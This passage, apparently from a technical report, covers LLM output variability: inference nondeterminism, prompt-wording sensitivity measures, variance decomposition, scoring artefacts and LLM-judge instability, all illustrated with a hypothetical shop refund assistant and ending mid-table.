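Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so any remaining noise must come from the scores. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the other 4 and gets 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds a huge number of values, and a tiny difference can decide a near tie between two tokens.

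Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that when a language model generates text, graphics chips do not add the results of their parallel calculations as they arrive, which is a common explanation for the changing order. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

According to the post, the main cause is the number of other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch, without mixing their contents, and its software chooses the order of additions partly by the batch's size. The same batch always gives the same results, but the shop's customer doesn't control how many other people are using the server. Her message may be in a small batch at night and a large one at noon.

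The lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are true, but every later token depended on which one the reply used.

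The effect on test scores can be much larger than in this example. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure caused accuracy at temperature zero to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

### What identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman then matched, but the new calculations were slower. A server running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies by default, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on this work for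 SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. vLLM, a similar program, also has a deterministic mode.

Later estimates of the cost vary widely:

- In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic reply cut the speed of a batch of 11 by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations.
- *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the batches by padding them instead of rewriting the calculations, and processed 15% to 324% more text than the rewritten version in the same time.
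- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay than with the chip vendor's standard software. This is the developers' measurement of their own system.

These figures have different baselines and hardware, so they don't give a single price for determinism.

The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang also don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them by comparing the raw scores for the next token bit by bit. They varied the batch size, whether the server split a long prompt into pieces, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. Three of the four configurations matched every time with Llama3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches on every kind of test with Gemma3-4B. A mismatch in the last digits of a score usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these results don't show how often the text would differ.

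Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a system whose scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both programs.

A shop that buys access to a model over the internet normally can't change how the server adds numbers. Even if it could, making the system deterministic would only hide some of the model's uncertainty. If "Yes" has a probability of 51% and "No" 49%, a deterministic system with greedy decoding will approve the refund every time, so the shop couldn't tell from repeated runs how close the decision was.

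### Repeatable answers that change with the wording

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on how gene activity differed between two conditions and asked them to select genes from it. Riasat ran each prompt ten times, and the answers hardly varied between runs. In one task that asked for the top 20 genes among borderline cases, all three models returned the same set every time.

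Riasat then used the Jaccard index to compare the lists produced by two wordings of a request for 20 genes. The index is the number of genes that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct genes across the two lists, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

| Model | Jaccard index between the two wordings | Shared genes, if each list has 20 |
|---|---|---|
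| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |

A tester who only repeated one of the prompts would have found Gemini perfectly reliable. However, the two prompts are not strictly equivalent. As Riasat acknowledges, one stresses statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini may have been following the instructions more closely than the other models.

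Claude's perfect score is not a reason to prefer it either. In a separate check, it listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and it found none of the right genes in the simplest task, which only required filtering one column. This failure may point to a problem with how the model received the table. Whatever the cause, repeating runs or comparing wordings would not have exposed the failure without a list of right answers.

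### What the usual measures miss

Suppose the shop tests four questions in five wordings and runs each prompt once. In this table, 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
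| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy is the same for every wording, but whether a customer with question 2 or 3 gets the right answer depends on how she phrases it. If each question has only two possible answers, the common measures give very different impressions of these results.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: best accuracy minus worst | 0 points | Changes in opposite directions on different questions |
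| Standard deviation of accuracy across wordings | 0 points | The same |
| Worst case: accuracy with the worst wording | 50% | Whether the same questions fail each time |
| Worst case by question: share right in every wording | 25% | The difference between one failure and many |
| Agreement: share of pairs of wordings with the same answer | 70% | Whether the answers are right |

Both worst-case figures and the spread also depend on how many wordings the shop tries. Suppose each reply has an 80% chance of being right regardless of wording, and the shop runs 100 questions once in each wording. Chance alone will produce an average spread of about 9 points with five wordings and about 16 points with 30 wordings. A large spread is therefore weak evidence of prompt sensitivity unless the tester also reports how much scores vary when the same wording is run again.

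Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for tasks in which a model sorts inputs into categories. Their sensitivity score needs no right answers. For each input, the tester averages the model's answer probabilities over all the wordings and calculates the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the answers are divided:

S = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

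where p(c) is the average probability of category c and C is the number of categories. The score is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers equally among the categories. In the worked example, questions 1 and 4 score 0 and the other two score 0.97, which gives an average of 0.49.

With this formula, random variation can look like sensitivity to wording. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time for every wording, the wording has no effect, but the score is 1. Errica and colleagues largely avoided the problem by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed. A tester who can't do this could subtract the average entropy within each wording from the score, which leaves only the part due to differences between wordings.

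Their consistency score compares two different inputs that belong in the same category. It is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two inputs' average probabilities. For the shop, the inputs could be two customers who are both entitled to refunds. If one gets a yes in 80% of the wordings and the other in 40%, the distance is 0.4 and the consistency is 0.6.

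Errica and colleagues suggest reading the two scores together. If both are high, they infer that rewording causes similar mistakes across the category, so the operator should work on the prompt. If sensitivity is high and consistency is low, the problem may be the model. But the averages don't show which wording led to which answer. If questions 2 and 3 belong to the same category, their consistency is 0.8, although with every wording the model gets one right and the other wrong. Changing the wording to correct the answer to question 2 would therefore make the answer to question 3 wrong.

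On a test with seven categories, Llama 3 70B had a low sensitivity of 0.04 with simple prompts, but it was right only about 63% of the time.

Two other measures came out in 2024. One, PromptSensiScore by Zhuo and colleagues, compares pairs of wordings of the same question and averages the absolute difference in their scores. When each answer scores 0 or 1, this average is the share of pairs in which one wording succeeds and the other fails, which is 0.3 in the example. It detects changes that cancel out in the overall accuracy, but misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

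POSIX, by Chatterjee and colleagues, measures how much the probability of a reply changes when the prompt that produced it is reworded. Like the next-token probabilities that Liu and Chu study, it can detect a shift before the answer changes. However, it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The probability of a reply can also fall because the model would now choose a different greeting, even if the refund decision is the same.

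### Splitting the variance

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let m be the overall accuracy, and let pᵢ be the accuracy on question i, averaged over the wordings. For each answer,

Y − m = (pᵢ − m) + (Y − pᵢ)

The first bracket is how much easier or harder the question is than average. The second is how far this particular answer departs from the usual result for that question. Squaring both sides and averaging over all the answers gives

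total variance = average of (pᵢ − m)² + average of (Y − pᵢ)²

Expanding the square also produces a term with the product of the two brackets. This term sums to zero because, within a question, pᵢ − m is constant and the departures from pᵢ add up to zero.

Because Y can only be 0 or 1, the average of (Y − pᵢ)² within a question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This average is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model gets it right half the time. For the four questions, m is 0.5.

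| | Accuracy pᵢ | Question part (pᵢ − m)² | Wording part pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Question 3 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The total variance is 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.25. The brittleness score is the share of this variance due to wording, here 0.12 / 0.25, or 48%, even though the spread is zero. Romanou and colleagues report that wording accounts for up to half of the variance for some real models.

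Because the brittleness score is a share of the total, it can be high for a model that rarely fails. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions in five wordings each and gets 49 of the 50 answers right. The wording part is 0.016 and the total is 0.0196, so the score is 82%. A shop that chose between two assistants by this score alone would prefer the one that is right half the time. The shop should report the wording part and the accuracy alongside the score.

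### Separating wording from chance

So far, the calculation has treated every difference within a question as an effect of wording, which we can't check with only one run per prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of tests scored by language models, uses three runs because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Romanou and colleagues used a single run, so they describe their wording part as an upper bound.

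With repeated runs, the variance has three parts:

- The question part is the variance between the questions' average scores, as before.
- The wording part is the variance between the wordings of the same question, after averaging over the runs.
- The chance part is the variance between runs of exactly the same prompt.

With only one run of each prompt, the table of ones and zeros has several possible explanations. At one extreme, the assistant would give the same answers on every run, and the differences between wordings are entirely due to the wording. At the other, question 2 has a 60% chance of a right answer in any wording and question 3 has a 40% chance, and the differences between wordings are due to chance.

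In a mixed case between these two, the model might answer question 2 correctly in 90% of runs with wordings 1, 3 and 5 and in 15% of runs with the other two. It might answer question 3 correctly in 10% of runs with wordings 1, 3 and 5 and in 85% with the other two. Average accuracy would still be 60% on question 2 and 40% on question 3.

| Part of the variance | Same answers on every run | Mixed case | Wording has no effect |
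|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.12 | 0.0675 | 0 |
| Chance | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.12 |
| Brittleness score | 48% | 27% | 0% |

The shop can estimate the variance due to chance by running each prompt twice and halving the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If a prompt has a probability q of a right answer, two runs differ in this way with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance q(1 − q).

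Averages over a few runs still contain some chance variation, which makes the wording part look too large. With R runs per prompt, the excess is roughly the chance part divided by R, and the shop should subtract it. In the mixed case, the excess is about 0.026 with two runs, a large correction to a wording part of 0.0675, and about 0.005 with ten runs.

The shop should calculate these figures from the individual answers rather than from how much the total score varies across several runs of the whole test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of a right answer each time. The noise estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on the answers to each question.

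### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the shop can afford 600 replies. It could use them on more questions, more wordings or more repeats. Messing provides a formula for the resulting error in the average accuracy. For one model at one temperature it simplifies to

error variance = V_q / N + V_w / W + V_qw / (N × W) + V_c / (N × W × R)

where N is the number of questions, W the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. V_q is the variance between questions and V_c is the variance due to chance. V_w covers wordings that do better or worse on all questions, while V_qw covers wordings that help with some questions and hurt with others, as in the worked example. The earlier wording part is the sum of these two.

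The last term is V_c divided by the total number of replies, so it stays the same however the shop divides those replies among questions, wordings and repeats. Every other term shrinks when the shop replaces repeats with new questions or wordings. To estimate average accuracy, the shop should therefore not repeat a prompt until it has run out of new ones.

The next table uses hypothetical values from a small pilot test: V_q = 0.13, V_w = 0.001, V_qw = 0.069 and V_c = 0.05. The standard error is the square root of the error variance.

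| Questions | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 points |
| 60 | 5 | 2 | 5.2 points |

With 600 questions in a single wording, the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives 2.0 points, about half the true figure. The formula leaves out the error from choosing a wording that happens to be unusually good or bad, and adding more questions would not remove that error.

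Messing tested such allocations on MMLU. The allocation guided by the formula used new questions first and added wordings when the questions ran out. Running every prompt three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Wording had little effect in this test, since accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a programming test. Depending on the model, 59% to 95% of the variance came from differences between tasks, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Even unlimited runs would therefore have cut the standard error by only 3% to 23%.

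Repeats are more useful when the shop wants to measure the effect of wording. Only the last row of the table can separate that effect from chance, although it has the largest error in average accuracy. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for language models that score answers, in which more items reduce the error from differences between items and more repeats reduce part of the noise from individual replies.

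The shop doesn't have to repeat every prompt, because it only needs to know how much replies vary by chance on average. It could run its 60 requests once in each of five wordings, for 300 replies, and then rerun 100 of those prompts chosen at random. It could use the remaining 200 replies for new requests.

Repeats also help when comparing two versions of the system prompt. If the shop tests both versions on the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, so much of the variance between questions cancels out and chance accounts for more of what is left. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. If each model gets a different set of questions, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging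 over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

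## How sensitive current models are, and how much is due to the scoring

When a test score changes with the wording of a prompt, either the model has changed its answer or the scoring program has failed to recognise the same answer in another form. Suppose a shop tests its assistant's answers about returns with a program that looks for the word "yes". The assistant replies "Yes, you can return them" to one wording and "You can return them" to another. The program marks the second reply as wrong, although it means the same as the first. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies comes from this kind of scoring.

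### Fixed rules against an LLM judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the replies first with fixed rules and then with an LLM judge, a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and assessed whether the reply was correct.

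The largest difference was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under the fixed rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the lowest score probably reflects the scoring more than Gemma's ability. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but this must be an error, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

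On the multiple-choice tests, the two methods scored different things. The fixed rule was log-likelihood scoring, which picks the possible answer that the model gives the highest probability, without reading a reply. One template asked for the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and a model about to write those words may give the bare letter "B" a low probability. The experiment therefore shows that these probabilities depend much more on the template than the model's written answers do. This is good for a shop, since its customers see only the written answers.

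*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase, instead of one fixed phrasing, narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores in open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. In the paper's experiments with smaller models, gaps shrank by at most 2.5 points.

Carefully written fixed rules can work well. On MATH, a set of maths problems, the rules matched equivalent expressions, and the ranking of the models was as steady under the rules as under the judge. But on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, "Fifty years" got only half marks under the rules when the reference answer was "50 years".

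### Steady averages, changing answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. Their marks closely matched the judge's. The table shows how often the choice of template didn't affect whether the answer was right.

| Test | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
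| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 19% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2-9B | 80% | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 20% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 30% |

The last column is the brittleness score from the previous section. The paper doesn't report this score, but it does report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement. For right-or-wrong marks under 12 templates, the brittleness score is (1 − kappa) × 11/12.

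Across all six tests, 73% of questions had the same result under all twelve templates. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and this happened for almost half of all GPQA Diamond questions. Hua and colleagues therefore understate the effect when they conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. However, requiring all twelve results to match is a strict standard. If every answer had a 2.6% chance of differing from the usual result, only 73% of questions would meet it (0.974^12). They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes may be random variation between runs.

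Their claim holds for average accuracy, which stays steady because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. It holds less well for individual answers, which are what a customer sees. Rankings are in between. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge when the judge replaced the rules, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting, alongside the average, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one.

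### Fifteen ways to change a question

The main evidence on the other side is *Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published in March 2026 and revised in October. They changed every question in six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, in 15 ways, from typos to full paraphrases. *Brittlebench* also reports smaller experiments on GSM8K and HumanEval.

In this study, a change counts as harmless if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, merged words or split words, and found only five that failed this test, including one where the phrase "greater than" was split. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and human raters gave nearly all of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality.

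A question can pass this check and still look very unlike a real message. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, while Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten. The table shows the average number of points two commercial models lost across the six tests. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 (78.6% on the originals) | GPT-5 (74.0% on the originals) |
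|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common small words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Extra spaces scattered through the text | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional phrase added | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Synonyms | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Sentences restructured | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 |

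Paraphrasing barely changed Claude's average score, but damaged text lowered it by several points. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written paraphrases may have been unusually easy.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. The researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, and it scored lower on the original questions than the far smaller Qwen3-4B, which got 75.7%. Each kind of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by four to six points, as did adding a persona or an emotional phrase. Because these losses are so similar, they might have a single cause, such as replies that the scoring program could not read, but this is a guess. The effect of paraphrasing also varied a lot between tests, so the 95% confidence interval for the largest of the three paraphrasing losses runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

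### Answers that the program could not read

*Brittlebench* instructed each model to put the letter of its answer inside a marked field, and the scoring program read only that field. A model that gave the right answer anywhere else got no credit.

This clearly affected some results. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt contained worked examples and had quotation marks around it. Guessing would score about 20% to 25%, so the scoring program probably found no valid answer in many of the model's replies.

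Two analyses by Romanou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much scoring contributes to the loss for Claude Opus 4.5. In their main results, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. In a separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, they left out every question for which their program could not extract an answer, and the same three changes lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. Unreadable answers may therefore explain nearly half of the loss in the main results. The estimate is loose because the two analyses may weight the six tests differently, but it suggests that Hua and colleagues are right about part of the effect and that a real loss of accuracy remains.

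### Rankings and shares of variance

A single change to the questions altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the ranking seem less stable than it is, because it counts even a swap between two models next to each other in the ranking, and two of the models were less than two points apart on the original questions. Claude and GPT-5 were not included in the ranking, so it doesn't show whether they would change places.

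How much the models' ranking changed depended on how the prompt was changed. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The three kinds of paraphrase averaged between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Adding new lines or quotation marks around the prompt lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, though unreadable answers probably contributed.

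Wording accounted for about half of the variance in correctness in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because they include variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. They would also rise or fall with the severity of the changes in wording.

The shares calculated from the students' marks, 19% to 30%, are close to the figure for the commercial models. The two studies used different models, questions and changes, so the similarity may be partly luck. But it suggests that their conclusions differ mainly because they use different standards for what counts as a small effect.

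### Sensitivity in the judges

An LLM judge also follows a prompt, so its verdicts could depend on the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received every item four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set. The researchers then compared how often a judge's verdicts matched across the two wordings with how often they matched on identical prompts. For example, when judging whether a statement was true, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in 100% of identical repeats and 95.6% of rewordings, a loss of 4.4 points.

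| Judge's task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Judges from the same vendor tend to behave alike, so the 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent judges would. After allowing for this, the researchers could show that the loss was larger than two points, their threshold for practical importance, only for the first two tasks. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

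These results don't overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had an easier task. It was given the right answer, and its instructions stayed essentially the same within each test. The risk is greater for a shop that uses a judge to rate its assistant's politeness from 1 to 5. If an employee rewords the judge's instructions between two tests, the average rating may change even though the assistant has not. The shop can avoid this by keeping the instructions fixed, or by rating the old replies again whenever it changes them.

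The benchmark replaces an earlier version that its creators withdrew after review, partly because the correct candidate always came first. The new version includes no judges from OpenAI, and nobody has independently checked that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports low agreement between reworded judging prompts. However, when its annotators rated whether the rewordings called for the same evaluation, the average score was only 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning.

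### GPT-5.2's 99 per cent

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on predicting what short Python programs would output for a given input. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99% of the published test questions right. The paper then tested the models on ten new inputs for each program. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97% of the programs, but GPT-5.2 did so for only 56%.

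The fall from 99% to 56% doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, because each new input makes a new question with a new answer, and because getting ten answers right out of ten is a stricter standard than getting one right out of one. GPT-5.2's ordinary accuracy on the new inputs was 80%.

Another part of the study did use equivalent prompts. It kept the inputs the same and rewrote the programs without changing what they do, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or renaming variables.

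| Model | Original program | Rewritten program | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

The 23-point loss from renaming variables may not show severe sensitivity, because GPT-5.2 also scored 76% when the researchers left the programs and inputs unchanged and only added instructions to consider data types and errors. It scored between 76% and 80% in every version of the test except the published questions with the published instructions.

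GPT-5.2 may have been trained on the published test and memorized the answers. If so, its real ability was always nearer 76%, and its original score was inflated. The added instructions also caused some mistakes, because the model began to predict errors in programs that ran normally. The researchers used each vendor's default settings, which may give the models different amounts of reasoning, so the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro is not entirely fair.

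### Size and reasoning

Larger models seem somewhat less sensitive to damaged text. Romanou and colleagues found that the worst word-level change lowered Qwen3 models' scores by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered scores by 7.2, 16.5 and 4.6 points respectively, so that loss did not consistently shrink with size. Alkaeed cites the work that introduced PromptSensiScore as evidence that larger models are comparatively robust.

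Operators can't assume that a larger or more expensive model will be more stable. Among the judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, stability didn't consistently improve with size across three Qwen3 models, and GPT-5.2 did worse on rewritten programs than GPT-5 Nano, which OpenAI sells as a smaller and cheaper option.

Step-by-step reasoning has an equally mixed record. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from damaged text only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points, and Zhu and colleagues found no consistent benefit when prompts contained typos. Reasoning has worked best against a different kind of change. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models to judge, from 0 to 100, how likely a cause or an effect was in short stories about the economy, society or the weather. They replaced meaningful names such as "interest rates" with random strings,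 and added irrelevant sentences. Reasoning made many models' judgments steadier, especially when the prompt contained irrelevant text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements barely varied, with or without explicit step-by-step instructions. The researchers scored each model on how strictly it relied on the causes named in the story, and Gemini stayed close to the maximum in every condition. The stories omit some of the probabilities needed for a calculation, so there is no right answer, and consistent judgements are not necessarily accurate. The score also combines 11 kinds of question, so it could hide small changes in individual judgements. Replacing "interest rates" with a random string is not a paraphrase, because it removes knowledge that a model might reasonably use.

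### Models released since mid-2026

Evidence on the newest models is limited and mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to paraphrase its 285 test questions. Two other models rejected any paraphrase that changed the task's meaning or constraints, which left 262. Across four models, the paraphrases produced no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour the study measures. However, each question had only one paraphrase, and opposite changes on different questions could have cancelled out.

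This fits Bakshi and colleagues' study of investment advice, in which three rewritten prompts only slightly changed the average result of models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

*AlienBench* (2026) uses an open-ended task. It asks models to invent a creature from another planet, and other models score how far the creature departs from familiar forms. It includes five alternatives to the standard prompt, written by hand, with different words for the verb, the creature and the planet.

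| Model | Lowest average score across six wordings | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.80 | 6.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 5.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.13 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.80 | 3.43 |

Among these four models, GPT-6 Astra tied for first under one wording and came last under another. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because a different word for "creature" can suggest a different kind of being. The averages also vary by chance. Still, anyone who compared the models' originality using a single prompt could easily have picked the wrong winner.

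The clearest change is that average accuracy on clean paraphrases now varies by less than a point in some strong models, though it is less certain that this sensitivity has shrunk over time. Using an LLM judge, Hua and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.0 for Mistral-7B, both older models. On ARC-Challenge, the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B had standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.1. Better scoring may explain much of the apparent improvement since the early studies.

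Current models are still sensitive in other ways. Typos and stray spaces lower strong models' scores by several points, at least when there are many of them. Ratings on a scale and creative work still depend on the wording, and individual answers can change even when the average score doesn't. The shop's refund decision is more like a factual question than a creative task such as the creature from another planet, so its average accuracy should be fairly steady across clean paraphrases, but hurried customers who misspell words may still get worse decisions.

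### When software reads the output

A researcher who wants to know whether a model can answer a question has good reason to ignore the answer's format, but the format matters to an operator whose software acts on the answer. If rewording the prompt makes the shop's assistant write "refund approved" where the payment program expects "yes", the customer would not receive her money, even though an LLM judge would mark the reply as correct.

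Code is an extreme example. When Romanou and colleagues damaged words in the HumanEval programming problems, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied stray spaces from the damaged words into their programs, so that "number" became "numbe r". The programs would not run, although a person could still see the intended logic.

In Liu and Meng's study of output formats, paraphrased requests often led to prose instead of a label. This can likewise be a scoring artefact, if a person will read the reply, or a real failure, if a program will use it.

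The shop should therefore score each reply twice. Suppose an employee or a judge finds the right decision in 194 of 200 replies to equivalent prompts (97%), but the payment program can read it in only 176 (88%).

If the shop used only the first score, it would launch an assistant that gives 18 customers a correct answer but no automatic processing. It might spend a week rewriting its explanation of the refund policy if it used only the second, even though three quarters of the failures come from the format of one line.

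## Reducing variation without retraining the model

An operator can make an assistant less sensitive to prompt wording without changing the model's weights, by changing the input, how the model generates its reply, or what happens to the reply afterwards. Most of these remedies are quick to set up, but many require extra processing for every message. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* adds that the sensitivity returns as soon as someone removes the remedy, because the model itself hasn't changed. Deterministic inference removes variation between repeated runs of the same prompt but not the effect of wording, so it isn't one of these remedies.

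### A clearer specification

The first thing to try is a more specific system prompt. If the shop's prompt gives customers 30 days without specifying whether the count starts on the order date or the delivery date, the model may use different start dates for two wordings of the same message. Adding a sentence that specifies the start date can fix this.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for what stable prompts have in common. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with irrelevant background, two in another tone, two with hedging and two with typos. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Across the instructions, the scores roughly followed

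average score = 93.6 − 1.08 × standard deviation

with the standard deviation taken over the 11 versions of an instruction. An instruction with a standard deviation of 5 would average about 88, and one with 20 about 72. The line accounts for 70% of the variance in the averages.

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but simple arithmetic may explain much of it. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20. If an instruction's scores average 95 out of 100, they can hardly vary a lot. The judge was also told to use the whole scale and to score answers differently even when the differences were subtle. It compared every answer with the original instruction, so an answer that correctly followed a hedged variant could lose marks.

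The stable, high-scoring instructions contained more specialist terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". These words may just be more common in tasks that are easier to do consistently. To better test whether the words themselves help, Xie and colleagues used an automatic prompt-refining agent to add them. The table shows the judge's scores before and after, for 2,000 samples per task.

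| Task | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
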